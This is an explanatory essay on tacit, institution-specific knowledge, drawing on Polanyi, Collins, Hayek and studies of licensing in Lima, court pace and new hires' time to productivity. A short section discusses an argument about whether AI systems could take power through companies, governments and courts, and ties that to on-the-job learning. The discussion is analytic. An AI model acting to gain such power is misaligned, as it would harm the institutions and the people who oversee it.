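# Tacit, Institution-Specific Knowledge and AI Agents

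## What is institution-specific tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot fully put into words. It is institution-specific when it concerns how a particular firm, agency or court works, and so loses much of its value elsewhere. For example, a bookkeeper who changes employers can still use double-entry bookkeeping, but no longer has any use for knowing which managers at the old firm answer email and which respond only in person.

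In a hypothetical case, a physiotherapist who has just joined a hospital requests an ultrasound scanner. The form is complete, the price is under the limit, the supplier is on the approved list and the department has the money. The purchasing committee still postpones the request twice, because nobody has spoken to the head of the equipment workshop, who would have to maintain the scanner. The form doesn't require her signature, but the committee's chair always asks whether she is happy with the purchase. No one has broken a rule, and no one tells the physiotherapist what went wrong, because the people at the meeting assume everybody knows to consult her first.

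*Nemawashi*, literally "digging around the roots", is the Japanese word for sounding out colleagues informally before making a formal proposal. According to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *From understanding to navigating Japanese business culture*, a guide for European companies, these conversations often happen over food and beer. A middle manager then writes the proposal, and everyone concerned adds a personal seal to it. By the time it reaches the president, there is little left to do but confirm it.

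*Nemawashi essential for conducting research in Japan* (Fetters, 1995) describes the process from a newcomer's perspective. In 1992, Fetters wanted to interview physicians at a Japanese hospital about end-of-life decisions. A Japanese adviser spent three weeks negotiating in person at six levels of the institution before the dean approved the project, then introduced Fetters to a senior physician in each department. Fetters advised other foreign researchers to treat an ethics committee's review as "necessary, but not sufficient". This is one project at one hospital, and it doesn't show what would have happened without the adviser's groundwork. How often practice departs from written procedure in this way would have to be measured.

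### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Its best-known statement, "we can know more than we can tell", is from Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains how this is possible. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them. Polanyi calls the first focal awareness and the second subsidiary awareness. Nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once, so a performer who attended entirely to the elements of a skill could not perform it.

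Recognizing a face has the same structure. We can pick out an acquaintance at a glance, but almost any description of the person's face would fit millions of people. In Polanyi's day, the British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips and chins, but the result served only as one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only in a film of him walking.

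Polanyi thought that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. He cites experiments in which people came to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked. Once someone pointed out the right ones, they were easy to notice. Motion studies can likewise identify some of the movements in a skill. Such descriptions leave out the knack of combining the movements, which each pupil has to find by trying. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks, but Polanyi thought this reading was useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside.

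In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that certain things are true. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would need to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end.

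Trying to fix the hospital's procedure by adding to it risks the same regress. If the purchasing form included an instruction to consult everyone affected, the physiotherapist would still have to judge who counts as affected. Applying a longer definition would also require judgment.

Ryle's point differs from Polanyi's, though the two are easily confused. Ryle allowed that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but learning that statement does not give someone the skill. Philosophers still argue about the theory behind this. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether there are two types of knowledge here. Other opponents of Ryle hold that a person can grasp the relevant truths without silently reciting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, this reply takes for granted the mental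 states in dispute. The dispute matters little for the hospital, since a newcomer who can only recite the handbook will struggle whichever theory is right.

### How laboratories copied the TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how such knowledge passes between organizations by tracing the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, after two years of secrecy, and in the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. A considerable literature on the device soon existed, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried.

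The laboratories that succeeded in building a working laser had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or people had moved between the two. A go-between who had never built one could not pass the skill on. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but no laser, and both failed.

Some of what the papers left out was quite ordinary. Collins later gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) was too high and the laser did not work. Builders who had visited another laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode, and they built one too.

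That can be said in one sentence, but often nobody said it because the people with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

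Scientists also withheld some information deliberately. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and one scientist admitted telling visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Nearly every laboratory preferred to give information to people who could offer something in return. Two North American laboratories were in contact because a member of the one seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other.

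Collins warned that the case was unusual. The field was new, so the builders had learned little of its unspoken craft as students, and the knowledge they lacked concerned visible objects, which made it easier for an interviewer to find. A study of seven laboratories also cannot show that written instructions must fail. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, detailed enough that an American laboratory set out to build from it, although the laboratory began by telephoning the article's authors.

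### Relational, somatic and collective

In 1974 Collins wrote as though tacit knowledge were all one kind. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) divided it into types according to what prevents people from putting it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because people are keeping it secret or don't realize that the other person needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) reports that Collins describes individuals as parasites on what the group knows.

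The examples usually mix the three. In Collins's analysis of a master baker, a machine could do much of the work, but the baker's judgment of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable comes from living among people who eat bread. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but by a shared standard the win would not count.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins says that relational and somatic knowledge could in principle be made explicit. Collective knowledge could not, "as far as we can foresee", though Collins leaves room for some future genius to explain how it works. Collins also reclassifies much of what the laser's builders had to learn in person as only relational. This matters for the scanner. Collins points out that relational knowledge feels just like the deeper kinds to a person who lacks it, because people acquire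 all of them by spending time with those who have them. An outsider's confusion about an institution is therefore poor evidence that its workings can't be described.

Collins also argues that we should not credit machines with knowledge at all, since they do not share our social life. We can leave that open here, because a machine's ability to get the scanner approved depends on what it does, whether or not we say it has knowledge.

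### Knowledge of time and place

Much of what insiders know is local and goes out of date, and is not deep in any of these senses. *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), centers its argument against central planning on this kind of knowledge. It contrasts scientific knowledge, which a panel of experts might command, with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples are a shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who deals in temporary opportunities, and anyone who knows of an idle machine or a surplus that could cover a shortage.

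A shipper can say which steamer has room, but the ship would have sailed by the time a planning office had collected that fact along with many others. The office would also have to group unlike things together to count them, losing differences that mattered for the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make such decisions.

In the same essay, Hayek also describes how little people need to know when prices guide them. When tin becomes scarce, its price goes up, and users all over the world economize without learning why. Hayek thought this economy of knowledge was the most significant fact about the price system. Inside a hospital, though, a physiotherapist can't learn from a price that the head of the workshop is displeased, so somebody has to find out.

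### What an outsider lacks

Classifying tacit knowledge by how it can be accessed is more useful than any of these theories alone for asking what an outsider could obtain, and how. The classification has four categories, one of which is not knowledge.

| What is missing | In the scanner case | What an outsider needs to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Written but private | A maintenance contract, on the hospital's internal drive, that covers only one manufacturer | Permission to read it, or some other way in |
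| Unwritten but sayable | "Talk to the head of the workshop before you submit anything" | Someone willing to answer, and the right question; failing that, a chance to watch |
| Hard to put into words | Hearing that her "let me think about it" means no | Practice, with feedback, among people who can already do it |
| Standing | She takes the call, and her yes settles the matter | Time, favors returned, a formal position, or an introduction from someone who has standing |

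People often find even private written material through a colleague, because they can have permission to read a document without knowing that it exists.

When knowledge is unwritten but can be put into words, the difficulty is usually knowing what to ask. In a guide, the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation describes a Danish chief executive whom the shoemaker Ecco sent to Japan. She called a brainstorming session at the office, and everyone sat silent. She had not known there was anything to ask beforehand, and learned only later that a surprise session on company premises was the wrong setting. On a subsequent visit she scheduled a session in the countryside, where people would stay together, and let the staff arrange it and choose its name. The guide presents this as a success. This is an anecdote from people who advise companies on Japan, but it shows how short the missing information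 can be.

Standing consists of trust, favors owed and authority, and information cannot replace it. The physiotherapist could learn everything about the workshop and its head and still be a stranger to her. However, someone with standing can use it on another person's behalf. Fetters knew no one influential at the Japanese hospital but could rely on the adviser, who did.

### Language models and agents

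A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, which depends on the billions of numbers inside the model, called weights. These are set by training. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and shifts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to Understanding AI's November 2023 newsletter essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. After this training, developers train a model further on tasks, adjusting the weights to favor attempts that score well.

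Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights. Any information it uses for a task, beyond what it learned in training, must be in its context window, the limited amount of text and other input it can consider at once. A model can learn a good deal from material placed there, such as a few worked examples or a page of house rules. Researchers call this in-context learning. When the window is cleared, its contents are lost unless someone, or the model itself, has saved them elsewhere.

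An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. If the task is to get the scanner approved, the model writes out an action, such as opening the purchasing policy. Ordinary software carries out the action and puts the result into the context window. The model then writes the next action, such as filling in the form, emailing the supplier or checking for a reply. If the workshop's role appears in no file the agent can open and nobody mentions it, the agent will not know about it, just as the physiotherapist did not. The physiotherapist will remember it next time, but the agent will do so only if the lesson is kept in saved notes or changed weights. Lasting improvement of this kind after deployment is called continual learning.

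A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data or experience to reach a given level of skill. Understanding AI compared a model in training to a slow student who may have to read thousands of documents on a topic to begin to understand it. That comparison applies to training, which adjusts the model's weights slowly; a model may need far fewer examples when they are in its context window. The difference is important in institutions because they supply so few examples. A purchasing committee that meets monthly offers twelve chances a year to learn what its chair cares about.

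### The argument about AI and power

The same essay applied Hayek's reasoning to AI risk. It argued that much economically valuable knowledge sits in people's heads and in private databases scattered across the world, so no single system could gather enough of it to take over.

A narrower argument is that an AI could gain power through companies, governments and courts only if it could work inside them about as well as capable insiders do. Insiders rely on local knowledge and standing, which take months or years on the job to acquire and which training data does not supply. According to this argument, current AI systems cannot learn on the job in this way, so they could not gain power through these institutions until someone builds systems that can.

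## How much of the way institutions work is unwritten?

The argument about power assumes that insiders rely on a great deal that nobody has written down. No one has measured what share of an institution's workings is unwritten, and it is hard to see what the unit would be. Researchers have instead compared official rules with practice in government offices, courts and firms, and have often found large gaps. Only some of these gaps conceal knowledge that a newcomer would need. For example, an official who speeds up a permit in return for a bribe also departs from the written procedure, but a newcomer could know all about the bribe and still lack the money to pay it.

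### Informal rules in government

*Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (Helmke and Levitsky, 2003) defines informal institutions as shared rules, usually unwritten, that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. Enforcement is essential to the definition. The custom that men take off their hats in church is an informal institution because others would disapprove if they didn't, whereas diners take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm.

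The definition also excludes much of what people call informal. Everyone may ignore a law without following a stable unwritten rule in its place. Corruption is an informal institution when superiors organize it or everybody expects it of officials, but not when badly paid officials take what they can get, because then a newcomer has no rule to learn.

Helmke and Levitsky sort informal institutions by whether the official rules work and whether people want roughly the results those rules would bring.

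| Type | Do the official rules work? | What people use the informal rule for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | Yes | Filling gaps in the official rules | The US Supreme Court's "Rule of Four": the court hears a case if four of the nine justices want to |
| Accommodating | Yes | Softening results they dislike but can't change | Chile's governing coalition shared power informally in the 1990s, under a constitution that gave the president most of it |
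| Substitutive | No | Getting what the official rules should have delivered | Mexico's government and an opposition party settled disputed elections by gentlemen's agreement while the electoral courts lacked credibility |
| Competing | No | Getting something the official rules forbid | Most Ghanaian civil servants in one study believed they would lose standing at home if they refused jobs and favors to their kin |

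In Argentina, the constitution gave Supreme Court justices secure tenure, but people widely expected each incoming government to stack the court. Helmke found that the justices responded more regularly to that expectation than to the constitution, so anyone who had read only the constitution would have misjudged them. The expectation was unwritten, but it can be explained in a sentence. In Ghana, a civil servant's relatives could explain the obligation to them just as easily, but an outsider who understood it would still have no standing in the village. Helmke and Levitsky chose their cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such rules are.

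Officials also use discretion where no shared rule, formal or informal, settles the matter. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have more cases than they have time for, and their instructions are often too vague or contradictory to decide each one. So they ration their attention, sort people into types and take shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy that the public receives. A caseworker can tell a new colleague which missing documents the office lets pass, but would find it harder to explain how to judge whether a frightened claimant is telling the truth. Lipsky made a general argument about many occupations and didn't measure how much of any one job is discretionary.

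### Getting a license in Lima

In the 1980s the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto tested what it took to follow all the written rules. As he recounts in Reason's *What's Wrong with Latin American Economies?*, his team set up a garment workshop with two sewing machines on the outskirts of Lima. Four students, including a lawyer, then went from window to window to register it. Working six hours a day, they needed 289 days. The same exercise in New York took his team four hours.

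Officials asked for bribes ten times. According to Crisis Magazine's *Peru's Silent Revolution*, the team had decided to pay only when it could not get an approval any other way, and it paid twice. De Soto, quoted by Patheos, puts the cost of registration at $1,231, or 31 times the monthly minimum wage. Accounts of the test vary a little. In Spokane Public Radio's *How Corruption Affects the Time It Takes to Do Business* (2015), de Soto says it took at least 278 eight-hour days, and the reporter counts 11 permits from seven ministries.

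De Soto used the result to explain why almost two-thirds of the hours that Peruvians worked fell outside the law. It is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. De Soto doesn't mention the students having any special connections, and they completed the process, though very slowly, by asking about each step at the next window. Most small traders skipped registration because that was quicker, and everyone in Lima knew they could. The poor mainly lacked time and money, and an outsider with plenty of both could have completed the process.

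This was one attempt at one kind of business, and the published evidence is thin. Bromley (1990), in *A New Path to Development?*, wrote that de Soto's book *The Other Path* gives many statistics from the institute's own research but has only one statistical table and no appendices. Bromley was convinced by de Soto's criticism of Peruvian bureaucracy, but not by the suggestion that rich countries had no such trouble. The US immigration service, for example, habitually used long delays to hold down demand.

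*Does Less Market Entry Regulation Generate More Entrepreneurs?* (Mullainathan and Schnabl, 2010) examines a later reform of municipal business licensing in Lima's Central District and shows more precisely what applicants had been missing. Before the reform, only about 30 percent of the businesses that bought an application form got a license. Many failed the safety inspection, and the municipality had never issued guidelines on what the inspectors required. Only the manager of the licensing department could sign licenses, so none were issued when the manager was out.

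The municipality then published a list of everything the inspectors would check. It also gave each applicant a single contact person, combined several inspections into one, and began licensing low-risk businesses before inspecting them. The legal requirements stayed the same, but the median wait among the firms that Mullainathan and Schnabl interviewed fell from 40 days to 16. The district licensed 8,517 new firms in the first year of the new process, up from 1,758 in the last year of the old one.

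The inspectors' requirements had been unwritten but could be put into words, and they fit on a list once somebody decided to write them down. It is unclear how much the list itself helped, because the municipality made many other changes at the same time, including lowering its fees. Each round of interviews covered about 50 firms, all of which had obtained a license.

### Deals and rules

*How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) makes a similar comparison across more than 100 countries, using two World Bank sources. For *Doing Business*, the Bank asked local experts how long a typical firm would need to comply fully with the regulations. For its Enterprise Surveys, it asked managers how long they had actually waited.

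The experts' median time for a construction permit was 210 days, while the average that firms reported was 59. Waiting times also varied widely among firms in the same country. In Ecuador, the legal time to start a business was 65 days. Of the 265 firms there that reported getting an operating license, the fastest tenth waited a day or less and the slowest tenth waited 60 days or more. The authors later published an updated version, in which the median times for construction permits were 177 days by law and 30 days as reported by firms, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015).

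Stricter rules affected some firms much more than others. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett compared countries where the legal time for a construction permit was 77 days with countries where it was 601. In the stricter countries, the predicted wait was 2.7 days longer for a firm at the 25th percentile of waiting times and 130 days longer for a firm at the 90th.

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) concluded in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* that when a weak state has strict regulations, the regulations create room for "deals" instead of working as rules. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019) explain in *Doing business in a deals world* that the result of a deal depends partly on who the investor is and what they do, such as bribing, lobbying or hiring a fixer. The formal rules may matter very little. Kar and colleagues cite research on Indonesia under President Suharto,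 where a substantial part of the market value of well-connected firms came from their connection to him.

A firm at the slow end may not know which office to visit first, which is something it could be told. Or it may know exactly whom to see but have no standing with that person, and the Indonesian evidence suggests that standing can be worth a great deal. Fixers complicate the matter because they sell outsiders some of the benefits of both knowledge and standing. The surveys can't separate these explanations.

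It is also unclear whether the fast firms are the ones that know whom to pay. In *Deals and Delays*, Freund, Hallward-Driemeier and Rijkers found that firms facing demands for bribes took about 1.5 times as long to get a construction permit, an operating license or an electrical connection as firms that did not have to pay. Perhaps officials delay the firms they think they can get bribes from. Short waits can also have opposite causes. Kar and colleagues found mostly quick deals both in Sudan, which they call a failing state, and in Malaysia, which they call a high-performing one.

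Part of the gap may exist because the experts and the managers were describing different cases. The experts had in mind a standard firm with 10 to 50 employees in the country's largest city, while the managers described whatever they had applied for. Firms that gave up before getting a permit had no waiting time to report. Even so, an external review published by the World Bank recommended that *Doing Business* collect much more data on what real firms experience. A reader who knew only the regulations would have badly misjudged how long a permit takes, usually by expecting too long a wait.

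### The pace of courts

Courts are a harder test because they write down more of what they do than almost any other institution. In *Justice Delayed*, Church, Carlson and colleagues (1978) measured how long cases took in 21 city courts across the United States and interviewed scores of judges, lawyers and court staff. The median tort case, a claim for injury or damage, took 288 days in New Orleans and 811 in Boston. The median criminal case took 33 days in the Michigan court that served Wayne County outside Detroit, and 328 in the Bronx.

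Caseload per judge, the usual explanation for slow courts, did not account for the differences in pace. The Bronx was slower with criminal cases than Wayne County, although it had 121 felony filings per criminal judge and Wayne County had 575. In civil cases, Miami had 519 tort filings per judge and a median time of 331 days, while San Diego had 179 filings per judge and a median of 574 days. Court size and the share of cases that went to trial did not explain the pace either. One formal arrangement did make a difference. Civil cases moved faster in courts that used individual calendars, which keep a case with the same judge.

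Church and colleagues concluded that the pace of litigation depended mostly on "local legal culture", the informal expectations and practices of judges, lawyers and staff. Church (1981) then tried to measure this culture directly in *Who Sets the Pace of Litigation in Urban Trial Courts?* and found that the legal community as a whole set the pace, not any one group within it. That makes it hard for a single judge to move cases faster than everyone considers normal.

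In the 1978 study, though, the case for culture rested largely on the failure of other explanations, and the courts were in different states with different laws. Dallas and Houston are both under Texas law, yet the median tort case took 322 days in Dallas and 594 in Houston. Houston's judges had more filings each than Dallas's, but only slightly more than Miami's. But pace can also differ between kinds of case in the same city. San Diego's criminal court was the second fastest of the 21, while its civil cases were among the slower ones.

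*Timely Justice in Criminal Cases*, a later and much larger study by Ostrom, Hamblin and colleagues, analyzed 1.2 million criminal cases from 21 states. Like the 1978 study, it found that neither a court's size nor its number of cases per judge explained its speed. The main drivers were the numbers of hearings and continuances (postponements) per case, both of which courts record. A newcomer could therefore learn from the files that a court postpones cases freely, but the files may not show why its judges tolerate this. Any local lawyer could probably explain the reason, so it is unwritten but can be put into words.

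How cases end also depends on the people who handle them together. In *Felony Justice* (1991, first published in 1977), Eisenstein and Jacob studied felony cases in Baltimore, Chicago and Detroit in 1972 and 1973. Schumann noted in a review that earlier research had found differences in style among prosecutors in these cities, including in how they used plea bargaining. Eisenstein and Jacob traced the differences mainly to the "courtroom workgroup", the judge, prosecutor and defense lawyer who deal with one another case after case.

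Much plea bargaining takes place outside the courtroom. According to the US Office of Justice Programs, participants use both written and unwritten rules, and the unwritten ones change in response to new laws. A colleague could tell a new defense lawyer the usual sentence for a first burglary, but sensing when a prosecutor's "final" offer isn't final takes practice. A prosecutor may also accept a familiar lawyer's word where a stranger would need proof. But close cooperation isn't always necessary. Eisenstein and Jacob pointed out in *Authors' Reply* that Baltimore's courtroom workgroups cooperated little and still produced a steady flow of convictions.

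### Copier repair and work-to-rule

The best-known study of this kind inside a firm is *Talking about Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr's account of Xerox technicians who repaired photocopiers at customers' offices. The technicians used company manuals that gave a sequence of tests for each kind of fault, but machines also broke down in ways the manuals' writers had not foreseen. In one case, the error codes were misleading. A technician and a more senior specialist worked out the real fault by telling each other about earlier breakdowns until the symptoms made sense.

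The technicians told such stories constantly, at meals and while working on broken machines. So they could put most of this knowledge into words, but they weren't sharing it with the people who wrote the manuals. Xerox later built a database called Eureka, where technicians recorded tips for one another. Recognizing that an old story fits a new machine is more of a skill, which a database of tips doesn't provide. Orr watched a small number of people closely and gives no figure for how often the manuals failed.

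Work-to-rule protests seem to test directly how well written rules work without unwritten practice. Workers stay on the job but follow the rules exactly and do nothing more. In July 1968, PATCO, a new organization of American air traffic controllers, told its members to keep aircraft strictly as far apart as the regulations demanded, and delays spread through the busiest airports. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who stopped traffic by obeying every rule in the traffic code. Scott concludes that formal order always depends on informal practices that the rules don't contain.

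The protests show that strict compliance would not have kept things running as usual. They are poor evidence of what happens when people don't know the normal practice, because the protesters know it and are choosing not to follow it. They also want delays, so they can choose the slowest reading of any ambiguous rule. A newcomer with only the rulebook would be trying to land planes on time, and could ask a colleague how much spacing people really left on a busy afternoon.

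### Knowing and being able to act

In several of these cases, something other than a lack of knowledge kept practice unchanged. Before the Lima reform, one of its two researchers attended a one-day workshop on the new licensing process. Participants complained that managers had no deputies, so some offices practically shut down when the manager was away. Many people had made the same complaint before, and nothing had changed. Mullainathan and Schnabl attribute this to weak incentives, since no organized group speaks for people who have yet to open a business, and a few officials profited from the old system. An outsider with a perfect description of the office would have known what the staff already knew and had no more power to fix it.

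The size of a gap is also a poor guide to how much a newcomer has to learn. A single fact, such as which fixer to hire, can account for a difference of hundreds of days between the legal wait and the real one. In the scanner case, one conversation with the head of the workshop would have prevented two postponements.

Outsiders can now read about many practices that were never official. The Rule of Four is in textbooks on American government. The political scientist Donald Matthews described the unwritten "folkways" of the US Senate, such as courtesy and a period of apprenticeship for new members. In 1844 Thomas Erskine May, who worked in the House of Commons library, published a guide to Parliament's practice that parliamentary clerks still update. Richard Crossman, a British minister in the 1960s, kept diaries that show in detail how civil servants managed their ministers. The British government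 tried and failed in court in 1975 to stop the diaries from being published.

Someone who has to act can't rely on published descriptions alone, because they go out of date, sometimes quickly. Helmke and Levitsky note that for much of the twentieth century Mexico's presidents chose their party's candidates under an unwritten rule, which collapsed during the 1990s. Even a current description is usually too general. A lawyer who had read *Felony Justice* would understand why workgroups matter, but would still have to find out which prosecutor in today's courthouse keeps promises.

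Some of what institutions write down is false, which is a different problem from leaving things unwritten. Kar and colleagues cite a study of environmental audits in which the pollution that firms reported clustered just below the legal limit and was only very weakly related to their real emissions. Someone working from the files would have had no reason to suspect the reports were false, unless they noticed how many firms had passed by the same small margin.

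## How long do new hires take to become productive?

According to the argument about power, insiders need months or years on the job to acquire what they know. Employers face a similar delay when they hire. Time to productivity is how long a new hire takes to reach a stated level of output, such as that of an experienced colleague. Published figures range from a few weeks to more than five years because jobs differ and people define "productive" differently. Only part of the delay comes from learning the institution rather than the trade.

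### The effect of the threshold

A simple learning curve shows how much depends on the level chosen. Suppose that

output at time t = L × (1 − e^(−t/T))

where L is the worker's long-run output, e is about 2.718, and T is a constant that is larger for slower learners. Output rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because each month closes the same fraction of whatever gap is left. The worker reaches a fraction p of long-run output at t = −T × ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm.

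A claims clerk whose long-run output is 20 files a day and whose T is three months would handle about 6 files a day after one month, 13 after three and 17 after six. She would reach half her long-run output after 2.1 months, 80 percent after 4.8, 95 percent after 9.0 and 99 percent after 13.8. A manager who only wants some relief for the rest of the team might call her productive in the third month, while one who waits until she has almost stopped improving would say it took more than a year. On this curve she never quite reaches 20 files a day, so there is no date when she becomes fully productive.

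While she learns, the employer loses a total of T months of full output, or three months' work in this case. This total doesn't depend on a threshold.

Real hires usually produce something on the first day. If the clerk started at 60 percent of her long-run output and still closed the remaining gap at the same rate, she would pass 95 percent after 6.2 months instead of 9.0.

### Measured output and managers' estimates

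The best figures come from jobs where each worker's output is counted. *Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) used records from Safelite, an American windshield replacement company, to follow 1,225 installers from their first month. Output rose 53 percent over the first year, so a new installer began at about two-thirds of the level reached a year later.

Some of that gain may not have come from learning. It was 62 percent for installers on hourly pay but 37 percent for those Safelite paid by the windshield. The piece-rate installers also started higher, at 2.12 windshields a day against 1.34, so some of the hourly workers may have been trying harder as the months passed. Weak installers also tended to leave early, so a plain comparison of newer and longer-serving staff would have made the early curve more than 50 percent steeper. Shaw and Lazear avoided this problem by tracking the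 same people over time.

*The Role of Peers in Estimating Tenure-Performance Profiles* reports that new call-center agents' performance rose by 64 percent in their first year. Agents who joined more experienced teams took 36 percent less time to match an experienced worker than those who joined less experienced teams. Time to productivity therefore depends partly on a new hire's colleagues, and AI tools that advise new call-center staff may shorten it in a similar way. Weiss found that newly hired production workers improved greatly in the first few months but not noticeably after six months.

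Shaw and Lazear expect more complex jobs to take longer to learn than windshield installation. The output of a purchasing manager, for example, is hard to count, so the evidence for most such jobs is bosses' estimates. For *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* (2022), Caplin, Lee and colleagues surveyed managers and owners at 2,747 Danish firms about the most common occupation at each. They asked how long a new employee aged 35 or older, with no relevant experience, would need before more time at the firm brought no substantial gain.

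The average answer was 2.2 years. It was 2.9 years for jobs that require a high level of knowledge, 2.3 for management and 1.5 for unskilled manual work. About half the firms said one year was enough, and a tenth said five years or more.

These are guesses about the end of the learning curve, where workers improve so slowly that a small change in the threshold moves the date a long way. One year was also the shortest answer a manager could give for an inexperienced hire, so a job that takes three months to learn counted as a year. Caplin and colleagues found that the managers' answers about occupations and starting wages agreed well with official records, but they couldn't check these guesses the same way because no official record shows when a worker stopped improving.

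People give shorter estimates when they are asked about a lower standard. In an American household survey that Caplin and colleagues cite, more than 80 percent of employees said a new person would need a year or less to become fully qualified for their job.

Some round figures have even less evidence behind them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation group METR, suggests that new hires begin to finish onboarding and generate economic value after about a month. The paper gives this as one reason to ask when AI agents will be able to do tasks that take a person a month, since such an agent might be able to pick up context as an employee does. But it only quotes a range for the length of onboarding, "a few weeks to more than a year", which would fit almost any figure.

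### Experienced people in new places

A beginner at Safelite had to learn both how to install windshields and how the company worked. Shaw and Lazear had no data from other companies, so they could not tell how much of an installer's skill would have been useful at a rival. New hires who already know the trade provide better evidence about institution-specific learning.

Caplin and colleagues also asked their managers about such people. The table shows the average number of years a new hire would need at the firm to reach the same final level.

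| Relevant experience elsewhere | All jobs | Jobs that take a beginner 1 year | Jobs that take a beginner 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 1–2 years | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 3–4 years | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 5–9 years | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 years or more | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

A veteran is still estimated to keep improving for about eight months on average, but may be doing most of the job well long before that. In the jobs that take longest to learn, however, enough experience elsewhere eliminates most of the 5.9 years, so most of that time is spent learning the occupation.

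Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied cardiac surgeons who operate at more than one hospital. This allows a stricter comparison, because the same person works at each hospital. A surgeon's performance at a hospital improved significantly with the number of procedures he or she had recently done there, but not with the number done at other hospitals (quoted in Healthcare Economist, 2009). They offer preliminary evidence that the reason is familiarity with a particular hospital's assets.

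This finding has limits. These surgeons were already trained, and the study measured the benefit of additional recent operations, not of everything they had learned. Surgeons also aren't assigned to hospitals at random, and a hospital may send more patients to a surgeon who does well there. But a later study, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, had similar results. It covers 71 surgeons and more than 6,500 procedures over the ten years after a new heart or chest operation came into use. Experience with the operation itself helped more than experience with related ones, and its benefit was also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon had gained it.

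*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) tracked 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were those ranked in the top four for an industry in a magazine's annual poll of money managers. After they changed banks, their performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later. This happened even though analysts who change banks would seem to have less to relearn than other new hires, since most work in the New York area and keep covering the same industry for the same clients.

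The decline varied widely with the kind of move. It was steepest for analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years and then caught up with analysts who had stayed. According to *Can They Take It With Them*, a journal article on star analysts, those who moved to a more capable firm or took teammates along showed no significant decline.

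Analysts who moved to banks with better resources also had to learn an unfamiliar bank. Either the resources made up for what they did not know, or they did not need to know much. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have obtained in under an hour. The analyst knew what to ask for but no longer had the assistant. Groysberg and colleagues also cite research that attributed 70 percent of a mutual fund's performance to the institution and 30 percent to its manager, but the institution's share includes data, staff and reputation, which a new employer can provide on the first day.

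Of these figures, the two-year dip after moves between similar banks comes closest to measuring the effect of unfamiliarity, but it is probably still too high. Colleagues who resented a star's pay avoided the newcomer and held back information, which reflects the newcomer's lack of standing rather than lack of knowledge. Groysberg later wrote in IESE Insight's *Transferable skills* that women stars often maintained their performance when they moved, partly because they had relied less on internal networks and partly because they chose their new employers more carefully.

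### METR's contractors

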